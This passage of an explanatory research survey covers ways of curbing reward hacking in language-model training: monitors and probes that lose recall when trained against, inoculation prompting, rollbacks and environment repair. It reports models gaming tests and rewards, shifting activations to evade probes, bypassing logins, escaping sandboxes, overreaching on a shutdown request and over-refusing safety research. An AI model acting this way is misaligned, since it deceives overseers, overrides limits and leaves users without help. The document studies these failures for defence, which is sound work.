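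A penalty can also make the monitor less reliable without any visible sign. In one run with a low threshold, the model never took up hacking. The probe flagged about 60% of responses early on, all of them wrongly, and almost none by the end. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on a fixed set of known hacks, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%. If the model had later found an exploit, the probe would have missed about half of the hacks. This gives developers a reason not to train against a monitor they want to keep reliable for audits. Anthropic has a policy of not training against its reinforcement learning monitors.

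Adding a second monitor may not solve this. In three runs trained against the Qwen3 judge, that judge's accuracy dropped by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training dropped by 30% to 34%.

### Penalizing or dropping

The earlier study made the most direct comparison between penalizing flagged responses and dropping them. With perfect labels, penalizing them held hacking near the untrained model's rate, while dropping them let it rise to 0.9%. Across all monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four of the runs that dropped flagged responses and in one of the runs that penalized them. At equal monitor accuracy, however, models trained with flagged responses dropped solved 2.3 percentage points more problems, presumably because mistaken penalties discouraged good code in the other runs.

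The earlier study also reported complete success with a probe and a penalty, which most of the later runs contradict. However, the earlier study trained its probe on actual hacks in the same kind of task, while the later probe was trained on unrelated examples of deception. Its runs were also half as long as the later ones.

Wong and colleagues again got good results when they went back to training a probe on actual hacks. They took the hacks from three unmonitored runs, and the probe had 92% recall on test data. When they repeated those runs with the same random seeds and a penalty, hacking didn't break out in any of them. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven runs with new seeds, but in those runs the model's activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's score. Developers can therefore use hacks found in one run to help build the monitor for the next, though rerunning training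 with the same seed is probably too expensive for most large models.

### Stronger judges and easier tasks

A judge's accuracy before training predicts little about how accurate it will stay during training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B both caught 67% of the hacks in the test data, with almost the same rate of false alarms. After training, models penalized by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems, while those penalized by Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%, barely more than the untrained model. In general, the more capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Reasoning before scoring made Qwen3 235B more accurate by the end of training and GLM 5.1 less accurate.

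Easier problems helped whether or not a monitor was used. The untrained model solved 20% of the standard set and 49% of the easiest one. On the easiest set, hacking started about 70 steps later on average, and the trained models scored 4 percentage points higher on the shared test problems. To check whether easier problems only postponed the hacking, Wong and colleagues doubled the length of these runs to 800 steps, and the hacking rate hardly changed. The benefit of easier problems is consistent with the formula, because a higher solve rate makes an honest attempt worth more and so lowers the recall that the monitor needs.

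Wong and colleagues then combined these findings in the medical and biography environments. They lowered the thresholds, replaced some hard prompts with easier ones, and either used a stronger judge or dropped the episodes flagged by a probe. The judge gave the better results:

- In the medical environment, the improved design cut the rate of agreeing with patients' wrong suggestions by 23.2 percentage points compared with no monitor. This brought it down to the level of a model trained without the loophole, at no cost in correct answers.
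- In the biography environment, the original judge had no effect, and the improved design reduced hacking by 86.2 percentage points, which eliminated it. About 32% of the facts in the biographies were then correct, compared with 11% without a monitor, 23% before training and 49% for a model trained without the loophole.

When they undid one change at a time in the biography environment, the lower threshold and the stronger judge turned out to be essential.

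Wong and colleagues nonetheless stress that no method fully stopped reward hacking without hurting performance. They appear to be judging all three environments together, since the medical results alone come close to that standard. They tested only one small model, in environments with a known loophole and reliable labels. Hacks in a company's training run are likely to be more varied and harder to define, which makes recall harder to measure.

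### Penalties in the reward and in the loss

A later experiment on a larger model had a more encouraging result. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on programming problems with three known exploits. To build a monitor before the model learned to hack, they had another language model write examples of hacking and of honest work, ran the original GPT-OSS-20B on them, and trained the monitor to tell the two apart from the model's activations. They then tested the monitor on responses from a version that had learned to hack. It flagged all 278 hacked responses and 14 of the 275 others.

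They compared two ways of using such a monitor. In reward shaping, each flagged token (a word or piece of a word) gets a reward of −4, and a response with many suspicious tokens loses the 4 points for passing the tests. The monitor affects the model only through these rewards. A direct loss penalty instead adds the monitor's score to the quantity that training minimizes, so the training program can calculate exactly how to change the weights to lower the score.

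Reward shaping kept hacking near zero in all three runs for 720 steps, twice the original training length, and raised the share of problems solved honestly. A simpler linear probe did about equally well when used the same way. Direct penalties mostly failed. Hacking broke out in every run with three of the four monitors tested, and in one of three runs with the fourth. After 720 steps, the monitors in these runs no longer flagged any of the known hacks at their original thresholds, while after reward shaping they still flagged nearly all of them.

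These monitors had far higher recall than the probe Wong and colleagues started with, and few false alarms, so according to the break-even formula, training would favor honest work by a wide margin. The exception was a monitor that often flagged ordinary text, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu stopped its reward-shaping run at step 90 because the reward had collapsed to zero. The positive results are less certain because the researchers chose one threshold after looking at responses from the hacking model, and because they counted hacks with rules for known exploits, which might have missed a new kind of hack.

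### Relabeling after the run

If an audit finds the hacks only after training, the developer can relabel them in the log and train again. Cundy and Gleave tested something close to this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When their lie detector labeled the responses with realistic levels of recall, the DPO-trained models lied less than 25% of the time. The model doesn't generate new responses during DPO, so it has little opportunity to discover lies that the detector misses. To use DPO on a training log, a developer would need an honest answer to pair with each flagged hack. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the experiment, had been trained for honesty beforehand, which may have made the task easier.

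Another approach uses the flagged episodes to correct the reward function, then rescores everything with the corrected function. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for models trained on human preferences, where a reward model stands in for human judgment. It first trains a network to score one response from the trained model above four from the model before training. The network's score serves as an estimate of what the training rewarded. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into separate features, then turns this estimate into a sum with one term for each feature.

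The hacks already found come in at this point. For each feature, Beigi and colleagues compare its average contribution on 100 to 500 known hacks with its usual contribution. If it raises the reward on the hacks and lies more than two standard deviations above its usual level, they count it as a hacking feature. This splits the estimated reward into two parts:

estimated reward = clean part + hacking part

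The developer can then continue training the model on the clean part alone, or on the clean part minus a multiple of the hacking part. The first option is similar to rescoring a flagged hack at zero, and the second to penalizing it, but both apply to every response with the same features, flagged or not.

Beigi and colleagues tested this on three problems: a synthetic task with a known true reward, a bias toward long answers, and excessive refusals. In the synthetic task, the original reward exceeded the true one by 1.86. The best of five existing methods reduced this gap to 1.08, while training on the clean part reduced it to 0.62 and subtracting the hacking part reduced it to 0.41. Training on the clean part also cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 10.8%, and subtracting the hacking part cut them to 8.2%, while the model still refused harmful requests. General abilities stayed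 within 3% of the original model's.

Subtraction therefore did better than removal, as in the group of eight. The method could also work against missed hacks that share features with the known ones. It can't do much about an exploit with different features, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that needing labeled examples limits its use against unanticipated hacks. They also didn't try it on coding exploits, and replacing a test file is quite unlike giving a wordy answer or refusing needlessly.

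An agent can learn to hack even a corrected reward if training goes on long enough. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to repair faulty rewards in simulated control tasks, then trained agents from scratch on the repaired rewards. The agents performed almost optimally in traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic management. In glucose monitoring, though, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends retraining for about as long as the repair took.

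## Changing the instructions under which hacks are trained

Discarding and relabeling affect only the hacks that a monitor flags, so the missed ones keep their reward. Developers who expect some hacks to always get through can instead try to change what the model learns from them. They leave the reward alone and change the instruction in the prompt, so that a model that tampers with the tests is doing as it was told. They can use the same instruction in every episode, so they don't have to find the individual hacks.

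Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed this method at the same time, in two papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Both tested it in supervised training.

### How inoculation prompting works

In one training example from Wichers and colleagues, the prompt asks for a function that finds the smallest prime divisor of a number. It includes a single test: for 10, the function should return 2. The recorded answer is a hack that returns 2 for every input. Inoculation then takes three steps:

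1. The developer adds an instruction to the prompt that asks for the hack, for instance by saying that the code should pass the given test and fail on all other inputs.
2. The model trains on the altered prompt and the unchanged answer.
3. At deployment, the developer leaves the instruction out. They can also add an opposite one that asks for a general solution.

Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on a dataset in which every answer was hard-coded in this way. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems than it had before training. They think it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code from the hacked answers. When half of the answers were correct solutions, all four instructions gave this improvement. The method also reduced sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

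Tan and colleagues studied a different problem, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. They trained GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause it, one of which consisted of reward hacks. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated the broad misbehavior in all three cases. But the models still showed the narrow behavior they had been trained on, even when the instruction was removed. A general instruction like this one may therefore prevent hacking from leading to broader misbehavior without stopping the hacking. In experiments by Wichers and colleagues, the instructions that reduced hacking described the hack.

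### Why permission should weaken the lesson

In supervised training, each step strengthens the model's preference for the recorded answer roughly in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gave that answer. If a hack has a probability of 1% under the plain prompt and 95% under an instruction that asks for it, adding the instruction reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.05. Tan and colleagues explain inoculation along these lines, arguing that the instruction makes the hack less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

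Another possible explanation is that a model that always sees the same unusual sentence next to a hack learns to hack when that sentence is present, whatever it says. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, found that arbitrary fixed prompts can also keep a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. This can weaken wanted traits too, since the model may tie them to the same prompt. Rephrasing the instruction from one example to the next reduced this effect.

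The meaning of the instruction also matters. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo that closely resembled a working instruction but didn't mention the flaw in the code, and it didn't prevent emergent misalignment. In the coding experiment of Wichers and colleagues, unrelated instructions, such as a request to follow a style guide, did much worse than instructions to hack. Both mechanisms are probably at work, in proportions that vary between experiments. The difference matters in deployment because a model that has only learned to associate hacking with a prompt may hack again when given a similar one.

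### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the instruction also affects which episodes the model produces, and a model with permission to hack usually hacks more. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which tests models on a version of the Countdown number game, reports hacking rates near 100% during inoculated training for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Both models almost stopped hacking once the instruction was removed.

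Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with GRPO. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hinted at ways to get around the tests. In some runs, they also told the model that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking counted as aligned behavior. The models in these runs learned to hack, but scored about the same on ten measures of misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. Without the instruction, models that learned to hack became clearly more misaligned. Jose and Stastny note that an earlier replication, by Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from inoculation. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a large benefit in their study of production reinforcement learning.

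Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this permission before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model then spoke favorably of hacking, even in debate. But after reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for ordinary reward-hacking models. At least at this scale, teaching the model that hacking is acceptable did not have the same benefit as saying so in the prompt.

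One objection is that the developer still trains on many hacks. If hacks crowd out honest attempts, the model has little chance to learn the task, and it learns nothing from a group in which every episode succeeds by hacking. Kohonen argues in *Vili Kohonen's Shortform* that inoculation shouldn't be used against reward hacking at all, because it mainly remedies bad generalization. He prefers recontextualization combined with steering the model away from hacks while it explores.

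### Recontextualization

Recontextualization, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced in *Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming without modifying the specification*, changes the instruction only for the training update. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model first answers under a prompt that discourages bad behavior. It is then trained on those answers as if they were responses to a prompt that permits bad behavior, which teaches it to behave well even when it has permission not to. Anthropic's alignment blog cites the work on recontextualization as evidence that changing prompts during reinforcement learning can mitigate reward hacking.

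Azarbal also co-wrote *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, where the change of prompt ran the other way and hacking rose.

To compare the two methods on the group of eight, suppose that permission to tamper with the tests raises the number of hacks from three to seven, while forbidding it lowers the number to one and adds one honest solution.

| | Ordinary training | Inoculation prompting | Recontextualization |
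|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction when the model answers | none | tampering allowed | tampering forbidden |
| Instruction in the update | none | tampering allowed | tampering allowed |
| Hacks | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Honest solutions | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Failures | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Advantage of each success | +1 | +0.38 | +1.29 |
| Honest share of the positive push | 25% | 0% | 67% |

Under recontextualization, most of the positive reinforcement goes to honest work. The one remaining hack is reinforced more strongly than in ordinary training, but the update ties the hack to an instruction that allows it.

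GRPO assumes that the model produced its episodes under the same prompt that the update uses, and recontextualization violates this assumption. The standard correction is to multiply each episode's contribution to the update by the ratio of its probability under the update's prompt to its probability under the original one. In the table, hacks make up 7/8 of the answers when tampering is allowed and 1/8 when it is forbidden, so a hack would get a weight of 7. Honest solutions would get a weight of 0, because the model produced none when tampering was allowed. The correction would therefore restore the update of ordinary inoculation prompting and remove the benefit of recontextualization, so a developer who wants that benefit has to leave the mismatch uncorrected.

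The hack that persists despite a prohibition may also be unusual. If the permissive instruction describes a different exploit, it does little to explain this hack, and the model could still learn the hack as a general habit.

### Rewriting the prompts in a log

A developer who finds hacks after a run can apply the same idea to the stored episodes:

1. Load a checkpoint from before the model learned the exploit.
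2. Write several instructions that ask for or permit the exploit, and see which of them most reliably makes this checkpoint hack.
3. Insert that instruction into the logged prompts, leaving the answers as they are.
4. Train the checkpoint on the successful episodes.
5. Test the new model without the instruction, and then with prompts that resemble it.

If the developer in the million-episode audit rewrites only the flagged prompts, the 2,000 missed hacks keep their plain prompts and affect training as they did before. Rewriting every prompt covers the missed hacks too, but an instruction that demands hacking doesn't match what the model did in most episodes. If 30% of honest episodes succeeded, the model would be ignoring the instruction in about 94% of the successful episodes.

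Wichers and colleagues tested an added instruction that doesn't match the data by inoculating datasets without any bad behavior. Performance on the tasks didn't fall significantly, although a model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions. These results don't show that the instruction still protects the model when a few hacks are scattered among many honest answers.

Tan and colleagues came closer to that situation. They mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a special string in the prompt, with 6,000 examples of secure code. In every example, they used the same instruction to tell the model that the assistant was malicious only when the prompt contained an unusual token. This greatly reduced the misbehavior the string could trigger, although the instruction neither named the string nor identified the insecure examples. Instructions without the condition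 worked much less well. For a training log, the equivalent might be to tell the model in every episode that it tampers with the tests when it can't solve a problem and otherwise writes an honest solution. That would be true of the whole log, including the missed hacks.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) recommends the opposite, giving the instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. The clean examples are split about equally among neutral prompts, unrelated statements and two kinds of negation of the instruction. This is meant to narrow the range of prompts that bring the trait back. The method could backfire if the audit is incomplete, because the missed hacks would count as clean. About half of the 2,000 missed hacks would then get a prompt that negates the instruction, and the model would learn to hack when told not to.

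### Old episodes under new prompts

Rewriting a log creates the same kind of mismatch as recontextualization, but a larger one, because the episodes may come from a much later version of the model. Small differences in token probability compound over a long answer. If the checkpoint gives each of 500 tokens a probability 1% lower than the model that wrote them did, the whole answer is about 150 times less likely (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066). The reasoning in the log can also clash with the new prompt, for instance when the model writes that it mustn't touch the tests and then changes them anyway.

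Dubiński and colleagues measured the effect of such a mismatch in supervised training. They had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B give deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained GPT-4.1 on each set of answers. When they tested it on unrelated questions with the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Training on its own answers also eliminated the misalignment under harmless or opposite variants of the prompt. In tests with two other models, this kind of misalignment was more common when the model was less likely to produce the training answers itself.

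Keeping the reasoning in the training data reduced misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time under the inoculation prompt after training on another model's answers without reasoning, compared with 3.1% when the data included full reasoning traces. However, the model that produced those traces had seen the inoculation prompt, so it explained the wrong answers as something the user wanted. Reasoning from an ordinary log doesn't include that explanation.

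The most direct test of rewriting a log went poorly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues also took recorded episodes, rewrote the prompts to say that hacking was okay, and ran supervised training on them. The resulting model was still misaligned, especially when it worked as an agent. Inoculating the run as it happens therefore looks considerably safer than rewriting its log afterwards, as far as broad misalignment is concerned. The evidence on hacking itself is more favorable to rewriting, since Wichers and colleagues also used recorded answers in their coding experiment, but those were short programs and not long agentic episodes.

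### When the behavior comes back

An inoculated model can look safe in ordinary tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles its training. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five datasets of harmful advice, with an instruction to be malicious. The inoculated models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the training instruction.

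Some triggers are harder to predict than a direct request for malice. Tan and colleagues brought misalignment back with the prompt "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues did so with a prompt asking for a direct, honest assistant, which had no such effect on the original model. In another of their experiments, training made a model identify itself as Hitler in 31% of its answers. Training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying mostly prevented this, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the same instruction was present at test time. Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters could also bring the persona back.

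Kwon and colleagues found that a prompt is more likely to be dangerous if it puts the model in an internal state like the one it was in during inoculated training. Similar wording was a weaker predictor. In the 7B model, the rank correlation with misalignment was 0.89 for similarity of internal state and 0.67 for similarity of text. A developer could use the internal-state measure to choose which prompts to test, although a correlation doesn't establish that the internal state causes the behavior.

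Replacing the instruction with an invented word doesn't avoid the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tries this and finds that mentioning a quarantine, a sandbox or a simulation raises misalignment. On questions similar to the training data, the misalignment score rose from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51.

These experiments mostly used supervised training on behavior worse than reward hacking. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation may work better for hacking, which models associate less strongly with malice, and for reinforcement learning, where models train on their own answers. They didn't test full reinforcement learning. For coding, the worrying case would be a user who asks the model to make the tests pass, an ordinary request that may resemble the inoculation prompt.

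*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) addresses the default behavior more directly. It trains a model on coding tasks under one prompt and adds a term that keeps its responses under the default prompt close to those of the original model. Adding this term reduced hacking under the training prompt from 49.8% to almost zero. Hacking was also almost zero under the other three prompts tested, and the model kept most of what it had learned about coding. Holding the model close to the original under the training prompt also stopped the hacking, but prevented most of the learning.

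### Choosing the instruction

Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that makes the model misbehave most before training. In four experiments, how much an instruction did this correlated with how well it worked as an inoculation, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. The method couldn't be used to choose an instruction for Qwen2-7B, which didn't hack under any of them, although some worked well in training. Models that refuse harmful requests pose a similar problem. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the bad behavior, and that asking the model to play a villain worked best of ten rephrasings.

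Small changes in wording can matter a good deal. In an experiment on sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". The developer also has to know roughly what the model will do wrong, which is hard for exploits that an audit has missed entirely, though an instruction that permits reward hacking in general might cover some of them. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (Jose, 2026) found that complex traits need specific instructions. One commenter replied that a detailed instruction might reduce bad generalization only because the model learns less of everything, so the test should also measure whether the model still learns what it should.

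Even a well-chosen instruction may suppress the hack without teaching the model to do the task. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* finds that inoculated models rarely correct a user's false claim. A coding model that has seen few honest solutions could likewise stop hacking but still fail to solve the problem. Wichers and colleagues also saw in preliminary experiments that longer training can weaken the protection.

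### Permission and the monitor

In its April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls inoculation a "backup mitigation" for misaligned generalization, used alongside checks of the environments before training and monitoring of the episodes during it. Inoculation is meant to limit the damage from bad behavior that remains in training despite these measures.

The backup can interfere with the monitoring, however. In Anthropic's test on realistic reward hacks, the monitor failed to flag one hack because an inoculation prompt described the behavior as permissible. If every episode includes the same instruction, a monitor that makes this mistake could miss the permitted exploit throughout the run, and the developer might never learn that the environment needs fixing. One remedy is to show the monitor the original prompt, so that it judges each episode by the task the developer intended.

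## Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint and retraining

When an audit finds hacks after the model has trained on them, the developer can load a checkpoint from before the model learned the exploit and train again from there. Restoring a checkpoint saved on day 20 of a run removes the effect of every episode from day 21 onward, whether or not the monitor flagged it. The developer doesn't have to find the missed hacks, count them or know what they taught the model. Restoring the checkpoint also undoes the exploit's indirect effects through later honest episodes.

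Rolling back discards all legitimate progress made since the checkpoint. It also works only if the developer can tell roughly when the model learned the exploit, has a checkpoint from before then, and fixes the flawed environments before resuming training.

### Finding a clean checkpoint

The first flagged hack gives only the latest date hacking could have begun, because the monitor may have missed earlier ones. Once reviewers understand the exploit, they can date the onset more reliably by running saved checkpoints on the flawed environment and measuring how often each one uses it. If the rate never falls during training, they can find the onset by binary search, which takes about six tests for 60 daily checkpoints.

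A checkpoint free of reward hacking may not exist. In Ward and colleagues' Countdown experiment, the model already hacked in 4.7% of episodes before reinforcement learning began. Rolling back can then reduce hacking to a low rate, but not to zero.

Unless the flaw is fixed, the restored model can exploit it for reward again. All ten of Wong and colleagues' unmonitored runs started from a model that didn't use the exploit and learned it within 400 steps, so rolling back alone might delay the problem by only a similar number of steps. Rolling back also erases what the model learned from exploits that nobody has found, but the model can learn them again if their environments stay in training.

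### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic rolled back part of the reinforcement learning run of Mythos Preview in February 2026. According to its August account, Anthropic had noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in the prompt, but the model had begun doing this even on tasks that didn't. It also kept gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding too many disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic took these habits as signs of reward hacking, went back three days to a checkpoint without them, and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn them again.

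Discarding or relabeling episodes would have been difficult here. A correct solution with a note to a nonexistent reviewer doesn't look like a hacked episode, so a monitor could easily pass it. The rollback removed the habit without anyone labeling the episodes that caused it.

The account gives no rates for either habit before or after the rollback, so it is hard to judge how completely the rollback worked. The run was still not free of reward hacking, since Anthropic wrote in April that it had mitigated but not eliminated its direct effects on the model.

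Anthropic detected Claude Sonnet 3.7's reward hacking only late in training, so a rollback could have discarded a large part of the run. Anthropic has been building monitoring tools since then, starting with a handful of classifiers and later adding an automated review of all environments before and during each run. By spring 2026, it was producing environments faster than this system could vet them, partly because a person had to rule on every flagged one. The company had also discovered that misconfigured software had exposed the model's reasoning to reward code.

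In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. Its environment quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software so that every environment and reward has to follow an agreed specification, while the people responsible for individual environments tested and fixed them. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using in production, some because they allowed reward hacking and others because they were misconfigured or contained broken tasks. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and certified again before returning to training. The share of episodes that were hacked may have been lower, because a broken task may offer no exploit and the model may rarely use an exploit that does exist.

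Anthropic admits that reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags and that detection missed other flawed environments. The company suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents, but that the gaps contributed to those it disclosed in the summer, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. After those incidents, it paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained closed pending manual review.

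Outside critics at Redwood Research see a more basic problem. Their *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which concerns the exposed reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), concludes that Anthropic's development processes aren't reliable enough for the rate of progress the company expects. In what it calls wild speculation, Redwood Research suggests that many groups were building environments in parallel, any of them could have made the mistake, and nobody was directly responsible for making sure they all avoided it.

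The same conditions would let exploitable environments into training, which is consistent with Anthropic's description of environments outpacing review. The common specification addresses part of the problem. In its April risk update, Anthropic conceded that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes reflected a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for much more capable models.

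### Repairing the environment

To discard or relabel hacks, a developer needs a monitor that catches each of them. To repair an environment, the monitor only has to catch one, provided that a reviewer recognizes the flaw behind it. If an environment produces m hacked episodes and the monitor catches each one independently with probability r, the chance that it catches at least one is

1 − (1 − r)ᵐ

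Even with a recall of 10%, 50 hacks raise the chance of catching at least one to 99.5%. If the model used the exploit 10,000 times, the monitor would miss about 9,000 hacks, but repairing the flaw removes the reward for all of them in the new run. This calculation assumes that the monitor misses hacks at random. If it can't detect the exploit at all, recall is zero and more hacks don't help.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. A monitor with a 1% false positive rate will flag about 100 of every 10,000 honest episodes, so nearly every large environment will have some false flags. A person then has to decide which environments are really flawed, and this step strained Anthropic's system. Mistakes also do more damage here, because wrongly dismissing one flag can leave a whole flawed environment in training.

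Suppose the developer repairs the scoring so that replaced tests no longer count, and the model makes the same eight attempts. All three hacks now score 0, and only the honest solution scores 1. The honest solution gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven episodes get −0.38, including the hack that the monitor missed. That hack's advantage was +1.41 whether the developer dropped the flagged episodes or rescored them at −1. But the repair can't teach the model to solve the problem, because if the group contained no honest solution, all eight episodes would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from them.

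Anthropic found a case suited to such a repair in the training of Claude Mythos 5. In a September 2026 assessment of four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes tasks in which the model had to operate a simulated website or application, but a flaw in the environment had made the intended solution unavailable. The model sometimes fabricated data, guessed large numbers of passwords or bypassed logins, reasoning that this was acceptable in a simulation. Such behavior appeared in about 0.025% of all training episodes, concentrated in a subset of these tasks. Its rate fell during training, so the behavior probably wasn't rewarded reliably. Repairing or removing a few tasks is still far easier than finding every such episode, and Anthropic has since repaired or removed many of the affected ones.

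Anthropic believes removing exploitable environments has benefited its later models. It tested them on simulated tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the isolated computing environment they work in. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic hasn't confirmed what caused the difference, and it had also changed its alignment training between models.

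### Why Anthropic doesn't train against its monitors

Anthropic could also turn its monitors' flags into penalties. Its April risk update explains why it doesn't. A model that trains directly on an alignment evaluation may learn to do well on it in a narrow way, so that the result no longer predicts behavior elsewhere. Anthropic calls this Goodharting, and notes that repeatedly adjusting the training to improve the same evaluation can have a similar effect. Its procedure for fixing problems therefore keeps three kinds of data apart:

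1. The monitors and audits serve as a final test. Anthropic doesn't train against them or use them to choose between possible fixes.
2. When they reveal a problem, staff build a simple evaluation that recreates it and try out fixes on that.
3. The training data for the fix come from a separate source that resembles neither.

Fixing a reward hack means finding and removing its root cause, such as an incorrect reward signal or a vulnerability in the environment. Other problems take more investigation. When a model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research, Anthropic traced this to an imbalance between existing datasets, which had taught the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. It then corrected the imbalance without training on any AI safety research requests. Mitigations for models that resorted to blackmail took several months to develop.

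The policy doesn't keep the monitors entirely separate from training, because Anthropic also uses them to filter data for supervised fine-tuning. Repairs also exert some indirect pressure. If a developer fixes every environment that the monitor flags, the remaining flaws are mostly ones it doesn't detect, and the model keeps training on those. This pressure is weaker than that of a penalty, because the model gets no reward for avoiding a flag, but a lack of flags becomes less reassuring after many rounds of repair.

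Anthropic faced the issue again in August, when it added a classifier to its higher-risk training environments. The version it built for evaluations blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. If the model lost its reward when the classifier blocked an attempt during training, the update would favor attempts that the classifier doesn't detect. Anthropic says it modified the training version to avoid rewarding evasion.

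### What a late discovery costs

The time lost to a rollback is roughly

days lost = detection delay + gap to the last clean checkpoint + repair time

If the checkpoint that Anthropic restored in February was clean, the company must have noticed the two habits within three days after they began. Noticing can take much longer when a monitor has low recall.

Suppose reviewers run their monitor on a random sample of 10,000 episodes a day, and a new exploit appears in 0.05% of episodes. The sample then contains five hacks a day, of which the monitor flags 5r. If reviewers need ten flagged examples to recognize the exploit among the false alarms, the delay is

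D = 10 / (5r) = 2/r days

This assumes that the exploit's share of episodes stays constant. An exploit that earns reward usually spreads, so the table also includes a case in which that share doubles every two days. In both cases, the last clean checkpoint is one day older than the exploit, and the repair takes two days.

| Recall on the exploit | Delay if it stays rare | Days lost | Delay if it spreads | Days lost |
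|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 days | 5.2 | 1.7 days | 4.7 |
| 50% | 4 days | 7 | 2.5 days | 5.5 |
| 10% | 20 days | 23 | 6.0 days | 9.0 |
| 2% | 100 days | 103 | 10.3 days | 13.3 |

Halving the monitor's recall doubles the delay if the exploit stays rare, but adds at most two days if it spreads, because the hacks become more common while the reviewers wait. By the time a monitor with 2% recall has flagged ten hacks, the exploit has grown to about 1.8% of episodes.

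A rollback is therefore hardest to justify for rare exploits that don't spread. In a 60-day run, a monitor with 2% recall would flag only six examples before training ended. Even with 10% recall, the developer would have to throw away three weeks of training in which 1,999 of every 2,000 episodes didn't use the exploit. Such an exploit has also had less influence on the model than one that spreads, although it may still have done harm.

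### Training onward without a rollback

If the reward hacking began too early in training for a rollback to be practical, the developer can keep the contaminated model and train it further on environments that reward the right behavior. This preserves the model's legitimate progress, but the new training has to overcome what the model learned from the missed hacks, which a rollback would have removed.

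Anthropic added environments of this kind to Mythos Preview's training after employees had begun using early versions in February. Its *System Card* (2026) describes some of the problems those employees encountered. In one case, a researcher asked the model to end a particular evaluation job, and it shut down all similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Monitoring during training had revealed loosely similar reward hacking, but Anthropic hadn't known how this would carry over to real use.

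The new environments tempt the model to escalate its privileges, act destructively when cleaning up or working around obstacles, or go beyond the scope of its task, and penalize it for doing so. In some, the episode begins after the bad action, which trains the model to admit what went wrong and avoid making it worse. None of the environments rewards completing the task, because that could encourage the model to do the same things covertly. Anthropic also made them unlike its evaluations and didn't try to copy the internal settings where the worst behavior had occurred, so any improvement in either had to come from generalization.

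Nearly all of the few dozen significant incidents involved earlier versions of the model. Anthropic considers the final version greatly improved, though not completely free of these tendencies. The company adjusted the training at several points, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the new environments.

Anthropic made a more direct comparison with Mythos 5. It trained one version with a few early alignment environments, such as tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where the model earned reward only for accepting failure. It trained a second version without these environments and with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its slightly worse alignment scores were within the usual variation between runs, so Anthropic released it.

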